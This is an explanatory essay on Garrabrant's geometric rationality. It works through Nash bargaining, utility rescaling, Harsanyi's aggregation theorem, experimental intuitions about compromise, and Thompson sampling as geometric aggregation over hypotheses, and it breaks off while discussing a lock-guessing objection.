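# Nash bargaining and geometric aggregation of subagents in Scott Garrabrant's geometric rationality

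## Nash bargaining, geometric means and the problem of comparing utilities

Nash bargaining is a rule for choosing on behalf of several parties who want different things. For each option, the parties' gains are multiplied together, and the option with the largest product is chosen. John Nash proposed the rule in 1950 for two people who could help each other in more than one way and had to settle on one of them. It also bears on the broader question of how to choose for several parties whose satisfactions have no common unit. A person's choices reveal how much they want one thing compared with another, but not how the strength of that desire compares with anybody else's.

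The mathematician Scott Garrabrant took up this question in *Geometric Rationality*, a sequence of eight posts published on the forum LessWrong in November and December 2022, and argued that multiplying is often the right answer. "Geometric rationality" is his name for a family of methods that tend to maximize a geometric expectation, a kind of average that multiplies where the ordinary average adds. The family includes Nash bargaining, Kelly betting (a rule for what fraction of one's money to stake on a bet), Thompson sampling (choosing each option with the probability one assigns to its being the best) and, arguably, Bayesian updating (the standard way of revising probabilities on new evidence).

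### Where utility numbers come from

Decision theorists usually derive utilities from choices between lotteries (prospects where each outcome has a stated probability) rather than by measuring pleasure. Suppose Maria prefers a concert to a film, and a film to an evening at home. We assign 0 to the evening at home and 1 to the concert. We then offer her either the film for certain or a lottery that gives her the concert with probability *p* and the evening at home otherwise. She takes the film when *p* is low and the lottery when *p* is high, and at some value in between she is indifferent. If that value is 0.6, the film has a utility of 0.6. Repeating this for every outcome gives a utility function, a set of numbers such that Maria always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

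This only works for someone whose preferences are consistent. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) starts from conditions similar to those in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The person can compare any two prospects, the ranking is transitive and has no sudden jumps, and mixing the same third prospect into two equally good ones leaves them equally good. The last condition is a form of the independence axiom, which Garrabrant rejects. An agent who meets conditions of this kind is called VNM-rational, after von Neumann and Morgenstern.

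The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we assign 10 to the evening at home and 60 to the concert, the film gets 40, and all of Maria's choices stay the same. In general, if *u* represents someone's preferences, then so does *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. Changing *b* moves the zero point, and changing *a* changes the scale. Neither change affects the ratios between differences in utility, so the film is 60% of the way from home to concert on both of Maria's scales. *Extending the Original Position* (Hammond, 2013) explains that these ratios reflect something real in a person's behavior, because they give the rate at which that person would trade a small chance of one improvement for a small chance of another.

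But nothing in Maria's choices ties her numbers to anyone else's. On this view, a statement such as "Sarah received more utility than Jordi did", an example from *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023), has no meaning. Economists have long disagreed about such comparisons. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts how Kenneth Arrow denied in 1951 that comparisons of utility between people mean anything, and how John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people can make them and should add the utilities up. Garrabrant sides with Arrow, but the problem remains even if there are good ways to compare two people's satisfactions, because those comparisons would still have to draw on something besides the two people's preferences.

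### Choosing without knowing who you are

One way to choose impartially is to imagine a veil of ignorance, where you pick an option before learning which of the affected people you are. The philosopher John Rawls made the phrase famous, but the economist William Vickrey had already described a version in 1945, in which a person chooses which economy to join, with an equal chance of becoming any of its members.

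The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* distinguishes a "thick" veil of ignorance from a "thin" one. Behind Rawls's thick veil, the parties know general facts about people and societies, but not their own values or the particular circumstances of their society. Behind the thin veil of Harsanyi and other utilitarians, the chooser knows everything, including everyone's desires, except which person they are. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, uses the thin veil and compares two rules for choosing behind it.

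Under the utilitarian rule, you maximize the expected utility of whoever you turn out to be. You first calculate each person's expected utility from an option, averaging over uncertainty about the world and any deliberate coin-flipping. You then average these expected utilities across people, weighting each by the probability that you are that person.

The egalitarian rule keeps the first layer and changes the second, so that it maximizes the lowest expected utility any person gets. If several options tie, Garrabrant's full version then raises the expected utility of everyone who can still gain without pushing anyone below that minimum, and repeats the process.

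SMK, a commenter on Garrabrant's post, pointed out that "egalitarianism" is a nonstandard name for the decision rule behind Rawls's theory. That seems right, since the rule is maximin, which judges an option by its worst outcome and ignores the gap between people that many egalitarians care about. The tie-breaking resembles the "lexical" variants described in *Original position arguments* (De Coninck and Van De Putte, 2024), which consider the worst-off first and then the second worst-off. But even the match with Rawls is loose, because his principle concerns things like income and wealth, not satisfied preferences.

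Anthony DiGiovanni objected to the word "utilitarian" because it usually refers to adding up welfare, not satisfied goals. He argued that if 99.99% of agents wanted nothing but paperclips, most utilitarians would presumably feel no duty to make paperclips. Caspar Oesterheld replied that the usage depends on the field. He said social choice theorists usually mean the preference version, since utility functions have a firm basis in preferences and numerical welfare has no comparable basis. Garrabrant agreed that the post was about preference utilitarianism and should have included a disclaimer.

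### The three missing quantities

Neither rule gives an answer until somebody supplies more information. Garrabrant lists three things that one might need:

1. the probability, behind the veil, of being each person;
2. the zero point of each person's utility function;
3. the scaling factor of each person's utility function.

The utilitarian rule needs the probabilities and the scaling factors. It doesn't need zero points, because adding a constant to someone's utilities changes the average for every option by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of options unchanged. The egalitarian rule needs the zero points and the scaling factors, because you can't find the lowest utility until everyone's utilities are on the same scale. It doesn't need the probabilities, although, as another commenter noticed, it still needs a list of the people you might be.

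So both rules need the scaling factors, and the choice of factors strongly affects the outcome. Hammond shows that in a utilitarian sum over a finite set of options, one can make any chosen individual a dictator by shrinking everyone else's scale far enough. Garrabrant's example uses two Muppets. Cookie Monster gets a "bazillion" utility from each cookie, so the utilitarian rule gives him nearly everything. Oscar the Grouch hates everything and never gets above a bazillionth of a unit, so the egalitarian rule devotes nearly everything to Oscar. In either case, the extreme numbers might come only from the unit used to record an ordinary person's preferences.

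Unfortunately, Garrabrant says he has "got nothing" for how to choose the scaling factors. The probabilities seem to him somewhat like an empirical matter, and the zero points seem to describe a default world, good enough to be a baseline and modest enough that everyone could do at least that well at once. Nash's rule is attractive because it needs only the probabilities and the zero points.

### Nash's problem and his solution

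Nash considered two people who can cooperate in various ways, where neither can affect the other without consent. He assumed that both are highly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. If they fail to agree, nothing happens, and he set both utilities to zero at this outcome, now usually called the disagreement point. Each possible deal can then be described by the two people's gains. Lotteries between deals also count as deals, which matters when the parties can't split what they want. If two people want one indivisible prize, giving it outright to either produces gains of 1 and 0, whose product is zero. A fair coin toss gives each an expected gain of ½, for a product of ¼.

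Nash then asked what conditions a reasonable solution should meet. Modern accounts list four:

- **Pareto optimality.** The parties don't settle on one option when another would make someone better off and no one worse off. (Nash asked for slightly less: they don't pass up an option that is better for both.)
- **Symmetry.** If the set of possible gains looks the same with the two parties swapped, they gain equally.
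- **Invariance to rescaling.** Changing the unit of one party's utility doesn't change which deal they reach. Nash built this into his set-up and didn't number it as an assumption.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Striking out deals that the parties would not have chosen leaves their choice where it was. Despite the name, this is a different requirement from the independence axiom for a single agent's preferences.

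If some deal benefits both sides, exactly one rule satisfies all four. Among the deals that leave neither party below zero, it selects the one that maximizes *u*₁ × *u*₂, the product of the two gains.

The proof is short. Choose units so that the deal with the largest product becomes the point (1, 1). No possible deal can now have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a deal into (1, 1) would push the product above 1. The whole set of deals therefore fits inside a big square that is symmetric between the parties and has one edge along the line where the gains sum to 2. If every point of that square were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would leave only (1, 1). Now strike out the points that aren't really available. The point (1, 1) survives, so by the last condition it is still the solution. (Garrabrant's own argument for multiplying relies on the same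 rescaling.)

### A worked example

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions, each with a stated utility to each of them. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 in total to Bill and 9 to Jack. Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 4 in total to Jack and 20 to Bill. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would fall to 56.

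The product is one of three equivalent ways to score these trades. The geometric mean of two gains is the square root of their product. Their expected logarithm, for someone with an even chance of being Bill or Jack, is the average of their logarithms, which is half the logarithm of their product. Taking a square root or a logarithm never changes which of two positive numbers is larger, so the same trade scores highest on all three. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* states more generally that maximizing any positive power of the product selects the same point. The table shows the scores for both trades, first in Nash's units and then with all of Jack's utilities multiplied by ten.

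| | Ball traded | Ball kept | Ball traded, Jack × 10 | Ball kept, Jack × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill's gain | 12 | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| Jack's gain | 5 | 4 | 50 | 40 |
| Sum | 17 | 18 | 62 | 54 |
| Smaller gain | 5 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Product | 60 | 56 | 600 | 560 |
| Geometric mean | 7.75 | 7.48 | 24.49 | 23.66 |
| Expected logarithm | 2.047 | 2.013 | 3.198 | 3.164 |

In Nash's units, maximizing the sum means Bill keeps the ball, and maximizing the smaller gain means he trades it. Multiplying Jack's numbers by ten reverses both results, even though it changes nothing about what Jack wants. Maximizing any of the measures in the last three rows means trading the ball in either unit. The new unit multiplies every product by ten and every geometric mean by the square root of ten, and it adds the same constant to every expected logarithm, so the order of the trades can't change. *Unpacking Geometric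 Rationality*, a later explainer on LessWrong, gives the example of Alice earning dollars and Bob earning yen. The product of their earnings is in dollar-yen, but finding the largest product doesn't require an exchange rate.

The same contrast appears in engineering. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) examines the price of anarchy, a measure of how much a system loses when its users act selfishly. In the paper's example, rescaling one player's utility changes the price of anarchy if welfare is a sum, but not if it is a Nash product.

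### Weights and zero points

Bill and Jack counted equally. To let some parties count for more, raise each gain to the power of that party's weight before multiplying. With gains *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on that add up to 1, the result is the geometric expectation:

G = *x*₁^*w*₁ × *x*₂^*w*₂ × … = exp(*w*₁ ln *x*₁ + *w*₂ ln *x*₂ + …)

The right-hand side is the exponential of the expected logarithm. Garrabrant reads the weights as the probabilities, behind the veil, of being each person, and equal weights give Nash's solution. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* suggests thinking of the weights as votes, so that a party with three votes enters the product three times. If Bill has three votes and Jack has one, trading the ball scores 12 × 12 × 12 × 5 = 8,640 and keeping it scores 14 × 14 × 14 × 4 = 10,976, so Bill keeps the ball. Each person's influence now depends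 on an exponent that someone has to choose openly, instead of on a scaling factor that an arbitrary choice of unit could alter.

The choice does depend on the zero point. Suppose Jack's gains were measured from a situation ten units worse for him than no trade. They would be 15 and 14 instead of 5 and 4. With equal weights, the products would then be 180 for trading the ball and 196 for keeping it, which reverses the choice. The rule must also discard any option that leaves a party below zero before multiplying, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

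Nash could set each person's zero at what they would have without a deal, which for two barterers is the goods they already own. A whole society has no such obvious fallback. *Quantifying Inefficiency* describes a 1979 proposal by Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura to measure everyone's gains from one of the worst states imaginable, such as the death of every member of society. The two baselines can lead to different choices. Someone who would do well without a deal has a higher zero under Nash's baseline and can hold out for more, but those prospects don't affect the zero that Kaneko and Nakamura use.

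## Garrabrant's argument for multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them

Nash derived his rule from conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet, while Garrabrant reaches it by asking when a utilitarian and an egalitarian would agree. Both need scaling factors for people's utilities, and nobody knows how to choose them, so Garrabrant looks for factors that would lead both to the same option. Under fairly mild assumptions, such factors always exist, and that option is the Nash solution.

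### The rescaling theorem

The theorem assumes that we already have everyone's zero points and weights, that we may choose between options at random, and that some option gives everyone a positive expected utility. Then there are scaling factors that make the same option best under both rules, and this option has the highest weighted product of expected utilities. The proof has four steps.

1. Record everyone's utility in any units at all, and find the option with the highest expected logarithm of utility. Call it N. It is the weighted Nash solution. Everyone gets something from N, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. No option with different utilities can tie with N, because the logarithm curves downward and a coin toss between the two would beat both.
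2. Divide each person's utility function by what that person gets from N. Everyone now gets exactly 1 from N. The division adds the same constant to every option's score, so N still has the highest expected logarithm.
3. Suppose some option B had an average utility of 1 + ε. Choose B with a small probability *p*, and N otherwise. The average utility is now 1 + *p*ε. Near 1, the logarithm of 1 + *t* is almost exactly *t*, so the average logarithm rises from 0 to about *p*ε. But N already had the highest average logarithm, so B can't exist. N is therefore best under the utilitarian rule.
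4. If an option gave everyone more than 1, its average would also exceed 1, which step 3 rules out. So no option has a lowest utility above 1, and N is best under the egalitarian rule too.

For example, suppose two people have to settle on a number *x* between 0 and 1, which gives the first a utility of *x* and the second a utility of 1 − *x*². The product of their utilities, *x* − *x*³, is largest where its slope, 1 − 3*x*², is zero. This happens at *x* = 1/√3, or about 0.577, where the first person gets 0.577 and the second gets 0.667. Multiplying the first person's utilities by √3 and the second's by 3/2 brings both of these values up to 1. The sum of the rescaled utilities, √3*x* + (3/2)(1 − *x*²), is also largest at 1/√3, where its slope, √3 − 3*x*, is zero. The lower of the two rescaled utilities is largest there too, because moving *x* in either direction brings one person below 1.

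| Rule | Best *x* in the original units | Best *x* after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| Highest product | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Highest minimum | 0.618 | 0.577 |

Abram Demski pointed out in a comment that Garrabrant proposes a way of scaling utilities shortly after saying that he has "got nothing". He's right, but the factors √3 and 3/2 depend on the available options rather than on the two people alone. If the second person's utility were 1 − *x*, the product would peak at *x* = ½ and both factors would be 2, even though the first person's utility would be the same function of *x*. A utilitarian who thinks there is a fact about how much each person's satisfaction counts has no reason to accept units that change with the available options. The theorem should appeal more to people who doubt there is such a fact but still want a rule that respects both intuitions.

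### Is the Nash solution the only one?

Caspar Oesterheld pointed out in the comments that the proof shows that the Nash solution has this property, but not that it is the only option that does. Garrabrant agreed, corrected the post and gave a counterexample with three equally likely people. The first can get any utility *a* up to 1. The other two get *b* and *c*, where *b*² + *c*² can't exceed 1. By symmetry, the Nash solution gives these two about 0.71 each.

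If we now shrink the first person's scale to a tenth, this person never gets above 0.1 and is the worst off under almost any division between the other two, so maximin hardly constrains that division. The division *b* = 0.6, *c* = 0.8 then maximizes the sum of the other two people's utilities if we scale the second person's by 0.6 and the third's by 0.8. Both rules now allow an option that isn't the Nash solution, and we could have done the same for many other divisions.

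Garrabrant fixes this by also requiring that everyone end up with the same utility, which he calls "arguably the true spirit of egalitarianism". Suppose an option gives everyone a utility of 1 and no option has a higher average utility. For any option, the average of the utilities' logarithms is at most the logarithm of their average, which is at most 0. The option that gives everyone 1 reaches exactly 0, so it is the Nash solution. Garrabrant wasn't sure whether the tie-breaking version of the egalitarian rule would also work. He says the problem doesn't arise with only two people.

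The central idea is much older than Garrabrant's post. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, accepted an outcome as the value of a game only if, under some scaling of the players' utilities, it is equitable and has the largest possible total payoff. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, credits Harsanyi's 1959 work and the published version of Shapley's paper with the result that only the Nash solution meets both objectives under some rescaling. Menahem Yaari discussed Shapley's approach in 1981, according to *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining*. Garrabrant adds unequal weights and interprets them as probabilities behind the veil of ignorance.

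People often describe the Nash solution as a compromise between utilitarianism and egalitarianism. It falls between the two in the table, and Rachmilevitch states that this holds for any two-person problem but showed in 2023 that it can fail with three people. Suppose a whole pie is worth 10 units to one person, 6 to a second and 1 to a third. The second person gets nothing if we maximize the sum and about 0.8 units if we maximize the minimum, but gets 2 units if we maximize the product.

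### Utility monsters and zero points

Suppose two parties divide ten cookies, and the first gets 1,000 units of utility per cookie while the second gets 1. The utilitarian rule gives all ten to the first party, who corresponds to Garrabrant's Cookie Monster. Maximin equalizes their utilities here, so the first party gets about 0.01 of a cookie and the second, who corresponds to Garrabrant's Oscar the Grouch, gets the rest. Nash's rule maximizes the product of their utilities. If the first party gets *c* cookies, that product is 1,000 × *c* × (10 − *c*), which is largest when each party gets five. The split would be the same with any positive number in place of 1,000.

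Sometimes the unit of utility means something, though. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) considers two agents who bargain over one item, where utility stands for willingness to pay. The first would pay $100 and the second $50, so it seems reasonable to give the item to the first. But a rule that ignores units treats this case the same as one where both would pay $50, so Nash's rule recommends a coin toss. The conflict mostly disappears if the agents can pay each other. The toss gives expected gains of $50 and $25, for a product of 1,250. If the first agent takes the item and pays the second $50, both gain $50 and the product is 2,500. But many things that people bargain over have no price, and then Nash's rule ignores the difference between wanting something badly and wanting it a little.

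The even split of the cookies also assumes that both parties would get nothing if they failed to agree. Suppose the second party would get four cookies by default. Its gain is then 6 − *c*, and the product of the gains, *c* × (6 − *c*), is largest at *c* = 3, so the split becomes three to seven. With a default of nine cookies, the first party would get only half a cookie. So a party can still be something like a utility monster under Nash's rule if it has a very good default, or persuades everyone else that it does.

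Multiplying utilities removes the arbitrary choice of unit but still requires an arbitrary choice of zero point. This is some progress, because a zero point describes a situation that people can investigate and argue about, while a unit of utility doesn't. Garrabrant suggests that a theory of the boundaries between agents might settle where the zero points should be. At the end of the sequence, he admits that several of its posts were propaganda that didn't draw attention to flaws, and the flaw he mentions is that he hasn't explained where the zero points come from.

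Negative utilities make this worse. If every available option leaves somebody below zero, as when a group has to share out a loss, Nash's rule gives no answer. We could add a constant to everyone's utilities to make them positive, but then the choice depends on the constant and, once again, on the arbitrary units used for each party's utility. If we add 11 units to both parties' utilities in the first cookie example, the product is highest when the first party gets all ten cookies. Eleven units are worth eleven cookies to the second party but only about a hundredth of a cookie to the first, so the rule treats the second party as somebody who already has plenty.

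### Harsanyi's case for adding

The main argument for adding utilities is a theorem Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that the individuals and the group all have VNM-rational preferences, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It follows that the group ranks options by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

A two-person case shows how the assumptions work together. The outcome (2, 0) gives the first person a utility of 2 and the second person 0. If the group treats people alike, it is indifferent between (2, 0) and (0, 2). By the independence axiom, a fair coin toss between them is exactly as good as either one. Each person expects a utility of 1 from the toss, so each is indifferent between the toss and getting (1, 1) for certain. The group then has to be indifferent too. So (1, 1) is no better than (2, 0), although multiplying the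 utilities gives 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (2, 0).

Anyone who prefers (1, 1) must reject some part of this argument. Garrabrant multiplies expected utilities, so the toss scores 1, which is more than either of its possible results scores. This violates the independence axiom. If we instead calculate the product for each result and then average, the toss scores 0 and (1, 1) scores 1. The group then strongly prefers (1, 1) to the toss, even though every member considers them equally good. This seems hard to defend, since it's unclear on whose behalf the group would be choosing.

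But violating independence also causes a problem. Suppose the group tosses the coin and the first person wins. The group now faces (2, 0), which scores 0, while another toss would score 1. If it ranks its options again after each toss, it will always toss again and never hand over the prize. A group that maximizes a weighted sum can't get into this position. I think this is the best reason to take Harsanyi's theorem seriously, and Garrabrant can only answer it by arguing that a rational agent may stick to a plan that it would no longer choose.

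The theorem also doesn't specify the weights in the sum, so the problem of choosing the scaling factors remains. Amartya Sen objected separately that utilities derived from choices between lotteries need not measure how well off people are. This objection matters less here because Garrabrant aims to satisfy preferences.

### Splitting $100

Suppose Alice and Bob have to divide $100, and each values every dollar equally. If Alice has a weight of 0.51 and Bob has 0.49, the weighted sum is highest when Alice gets all $100. If we swap the weights, it is highest when Bob gets all of it. If the weights are equal, every split gives the same sum, so no weights make an even split better than both extremes.

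With a weighted product, if Alice gets *x* dollars and has weight *w*, the score is *x*^*w* × (100 − *x*)^(1 − *w*). It peaks where *w*/*x* = (1 − *w*)/(100 − *x*), which gives *x* = 100*w*. So with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, Alice gets $51 and Bob gets $49.

A utilitarian can fairly reply that an extra dollar usually matters less to real people when they already have many, so a sum of utilities favors sharing too. If both utilities were the square root of the money received, equal weights would give $50 each. But this reply doesn't work when the parties divide chances of winning an indivisible prize. Expected utility is always proportional to the probability of winning, so a weighted sum never favors a lottery over both ways of giving the prize to one party outright.

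### Choosing the weights afterwards

The weights in a product are flexible enough to fit almost any sensible outcome. Take a Pareto optimal option that gives everyone a positive utility, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. Because the parties can randomize, there are weights *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on that put this option at least in a tie for the highest weighted sum. If all of these are positive, set

*w*₁ = *a*₁*p*₁ / (*a*₁*p*₁ + *a*₂*p*₂ + …)

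and do the same for everyone else. With these weights as exponents, the option has the highest weighted product, and no option with different utilities ties with it.

To see why, we can compare it with any other option, with utilities *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on. The weighted average of the logarithms of *u*₁/*p*₁, *u*₂/*p*₂ and so on is at most the logarithm of the weighted average of these ratios. The weighted average of the ratios equals the other option's weighted sum divided by the original option's, and this is at most 1. So the other option's product can't be higher, and it is equal only if both options give each person the same utility.

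In the earlier example with utilities *x* and 1 − *x*², the formula gives the first person a weight of 2*x*²/(1 + *x*²). At Nash's solution, *x* = 1/√3, this weight is ½, as it should be. At *x* = 0.99, where the second person gets only 0.02, the weight is 0.99. The first person could force this deal on the second and then claim that it respects weights of 99% and 1%. Nearly every Pareto optimal deal has weights that fit it in this way, so their existence is no reason to choose a particular deal. The weights justify a choice only if there was a reason for them beforehand, such as an equal chance of being either person.

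### How people choose compromises

Garrabrant also conjectures that people naturally incline toward geometric reasoning, perhaps because evolution favored it. He says the question is probably best treated empirically and that he hasn't looked deeply into the data. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, ran an experiment relevant to part of this conjecture. They asked participants to advise a local health department by picking the "best compromise" from three proposals, each with different effects on three equally large groups.

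In one scenario, a proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two. Another cuts it by $51 for all three. The first has the higher sum, 203 against 153, but the second has a product about thirteen times as high. In 18 scenarios where the highest sum and the highest product belonged to different options, participants who saw only the numbers chose the option with the highest product in 116 of 216 answers and the one with the highest sum in 37. Other participants also saw charts. Depending on the charts, they chose the highest product in 145 to 165 of 216 answers and the highest sum in 24 to 38. They chose the highest product more often even with a chart designed to make the sum easy to see.

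Participants clearly preferred the product to the sum, but they may not have been multiplying. An even split often has both the highest product and the highest minimum, so they could have been following maximin, which picks the option with the highest minimum. Moore and colleagues checked the cases where the two rules disagreed, and participants preferred the product there too. The product also did better than a sum with a penalty for inequality wherever those two disagreed. At two of the penalty sizes they never disagreed, so the experiment doesn't rule out that people were adding with a moderate dislike of inequality.

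The participants were also unusual. They were experienced online workers in the United States, and only 646 of 3,239 candidates passed the qualifying test on reading charts. Even so, when they had no charts and both rules favored the same option, they chose it in only 56 of 132 answers, not far above the one third expected from guessing. The word "compromise" may also have made them less likely to choose lopsided proposals.

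A more basic limitation is that the experimenters measured every group's benefits in a shared unit (dollars, minutes, days or years), starting from a zero they had fixed. Participants never had to compare satisfactions without a common unit, which is where Garrabrant most wants to multiply. The results support his view that people care about fairness between groups, but they don't test his answer to the problem of scaling.

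Malter and Metcalfe's *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral* asked people about morality instead of compromise. Over 80% of participants judged the Nash outcome immoral in one scenario, and a plurality did in the other. The paper discusses both Nash's bargaining solution and Nash equilibria, which are a different concept, so it's hard to say how strongly these results count against multiplying utilities in particular. But people can evidently regard an outcome as a rational agreement and still think it wrong.

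## Hypotheses as subagents: exploration, exploitation and where to stop adding

The veil of ignorance argument for multiplying relied on uncertainty about who you are. Garrabrant extends it to uncertainty about the world. Before you see how a coin has landed, you could be someone facing heads or someone facing tails, and your decision affects both. He treats these two possible selves as parties to the decision, each weighted by its probability.

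Suppose you have $100, think a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and can bet any amount on either side at even odds. Betting everything on heads gives the highest expected wealth but leaves you with nothing if the coin lands tails. Now imagine one self for each outcome, each controlling a share of the money equal to its probability. The heads self bets $60 on heads and the tails self bets $40 on tails. These bets partly cancel, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads and a final wealth of $120 or $80. This is the Kelly bet, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Splitting the money this way only works when both sides of the bet have the same fair odds. If each winning dollar earns only 95 cents, betting on both sides wastes money, and the two selves do better by bargaining. They agree to bet about $17.89 on heads, which leaves the heads self with the same $117 as separate bets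 would and the tails self with about $82 instead of $78.

### Three decision rules

Garrabrant then considers an agent that has to learn as it goes. Each day it chooses an action, observes what happens and collects a reward. It knows which observations are rewarding, but not which hypothesis about its environment is true, and it cares only about the next reward. Let P(*h*) be the current probability of hypothesis *h*, *r*(*h*, *a*) the expected reward of action *a* if *h* is true, and *m*(*h*) the best action if *h* is true. The agent may randomize, so it has to choose a probability *p*(*a*) for each action. Garrabrant compares three rules:

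1. Expected reward: maximize the sum of P(*h*) × *p*(*a*) × *r*(*h*, *a*) over all hypotheses and actions.
2. Plurality: maximize the sum of P(*h*) × *p*(*m*(*h*)) over all hypotheses.
3. Thompson sampling: maximize the product of *p*(*m*(*h*))^P(*h*) over all hypotheses.

Garrabrant calls the first rule "AIXI", after Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent, although Hutter's AIXI also plans ahead and starts from a particular set of probabilities. The second rule maximizes the chance of choosing the best action. The third replaces the ordinary expectation of that chance with a geometric one.

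Suppose action *a* is best with probability 0.7 and action *b* with probability 0.3, and the best action earns 1 while the other earns nothing. If the agent chooses *a* with probability *p*, the first two rules both give a score of 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = 1, so an agent following either rule always chooses *a*. The third rule gives *p*^0.7 × (1 − *p*)^0.3, which has the same form as Alice and Bob's weighted division of $100 and peaks at *p* = 0.7, so the agent chooses *a* 70% of the time. Thompson sampling is usually described as picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and then doing whatever is best if it's true, which gives the same result.

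Randomizing lowers accuracy in the short run. Always choosing *a* is right 70% of the time, while Thompson sampling is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. But the last two rules don't depend on the size of the rewards. If *b* earned 10 under the second hypothesis, its expected reward would be 3, against 0.7 for *a*, and the first rule would switch to *b* while the other two would not change. Garrabrant counts this as some protection against "Pascal's mugging", where the promise of an enormous reward outweighs its tiny probability.

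### Learning whether there are wolves

The benefit of randomizing comes later. Suppose a hypothesis is right about everything except that it predicts wolves will eat you if you take action *a*, when in fact there are no wolves and *a* is the best action. If this hypothesis starts out probable enough, an agent following either of the first two rules never takes *a*. The agent therefore never sees evidence against the hypothesis, because its other predictions all come true.

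The standard fix is to take a random action with some small probability every day. The agent then learns that there are no wolves, but it keeps making random mistakes forever. Letting the probability fade, say to 1/*t* on day *t*, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the hypothesis predicts wolves only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which might be the days that matter most. The chances of a random action on those days are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to only 1. Even if every random action were *a*, the agent would have about a 29% chance of never trying it on those days.

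Thompson sampling avoids this because it randomizes only when hypotheses disagree about what to do. Suppose the truth is that *a* earns more than *b*, while some other hypothesis has them the other way round. That hypothesis must be wrong about the expected reward of at least one of them. Thompson sampling takes *a* at least as often as the probability of the true hypothesis, and *b* at least as often as the probability of the false one. So while both remain plausible, the agent keeps collecting evidence that separates them. Any hypothesis that disagrees with the truth infinitely often eventually loses its influence, and the probability of taking the right action approaches 1. (Garrabrant's own sketch puts the evidence on days when the agent acts wrongly, but in the wolves example it comes from taking the right action.)

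The argument assumes that the true hypothesis starts with positive probability, that the best action is better by a margin that doesn't shrink toward zero, and that feedback is good enough for caring about the next reward to make sense. Mistakes must also be recoverable, because if there really were wolves and the agent thought this 90% likely, it would still take *a* about one day in ten.

### What the published theory supports

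In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved a similar result for agents that plan ahead. Their agent picks a hypothesis at random, follows the best plan for it over a long stretch, and then picks again. If the true environment is on its list of hypotheses, its expected shortfall from the best possible performance tends to zero. It can still make infinitely many mistakes. In their example, a path might unlock at some unknown date, so the agent has to keep checking it forever. To show that the agent's average loss per step also tends to zero, they had to assume that it can recover from its mistakes. Without that assumption, such an agent must "explore all the traps because they might contain hidden treasure", and once it falls into one, every action counts as optimal because no action can improve its situation.

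A newer theorem fits Garrabrant's formula more closely, because it is also only about whether the agent chose the best action. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes, on average, as any other policy, assuming that trying one option reveals nothing about the others. An early version of GPT-5.6 found the proof. A single choice between two options shows where the factor of two comes from. If one option is 99% likely to be best, taking it is wrong 1% of the time, while Thompson sampling is wrong 1.98% of the time.

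Choosing in proportion to probability is a good way to explore, but there's no reason to think it explores exactly the right amount. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, showed that with two options, Thompson sampling minimizes the square of the expected loss on the next choice, plus a term that discourages greedy choices while it remains uncertain which option is better. This explains the method without appealing to fairness between hypotheses. It also let them compare Thompson sampling with the best policy for their long-run measure, which did better. When one option is well understood and the other looks slightly worse but is much more uncertain, the best policy always tries the uncertain one, while Thompson sampling tries it a little under half the time.

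Thompson sampling can also explore too little when there are many unknown quantities. Anand and Liaw (2025), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, tested a variant that favors hypotheses that predict high rewards. It generally beat ordinary Thompson sampling on simpler statistical models but tended to do worse with neural networks, where the agent can only approximate the probabilities.

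The assumption about the true hypothesis matters in practice too. In simulations in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025), the average loss persisted when the agent's model was wrong. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) warns that Thompson sampling can do badly even when the prior only understates the probability that the best action is best.

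Garrabrant's comparison is also somewhat unfair to adding, because his expected-reward agent looks only one step ahead. An agent that adds up its rewards over a long future has a reason to explore, since what it learns now can increase its later rewards. But if it discounts future rewards, it may stop exploring too soon, and Qu and colleagues point out that the policy with the highest expected discounted reward can settle permanently on the worse option. The wolves are therefore a bigger problem for short-sighted adding than for adding in general.

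### The six-digit lock

A commenter on Garrabrant's post objected that Thompson sampling is too perfectionistic. Suppose a suitcase has a six-digit lock. Each turn, a right guess earns 10, a wrong guess earns 1, and passing earns 9. The first guess has an expected reward of 1.000009, so passing is better. But Thompson sampling never passes, because whatever the combination is, the best action is to enter it. The commenter also supposed that you could pass and still find out whether a guess was right, so guessing has no extra value as a way to learn the combination.

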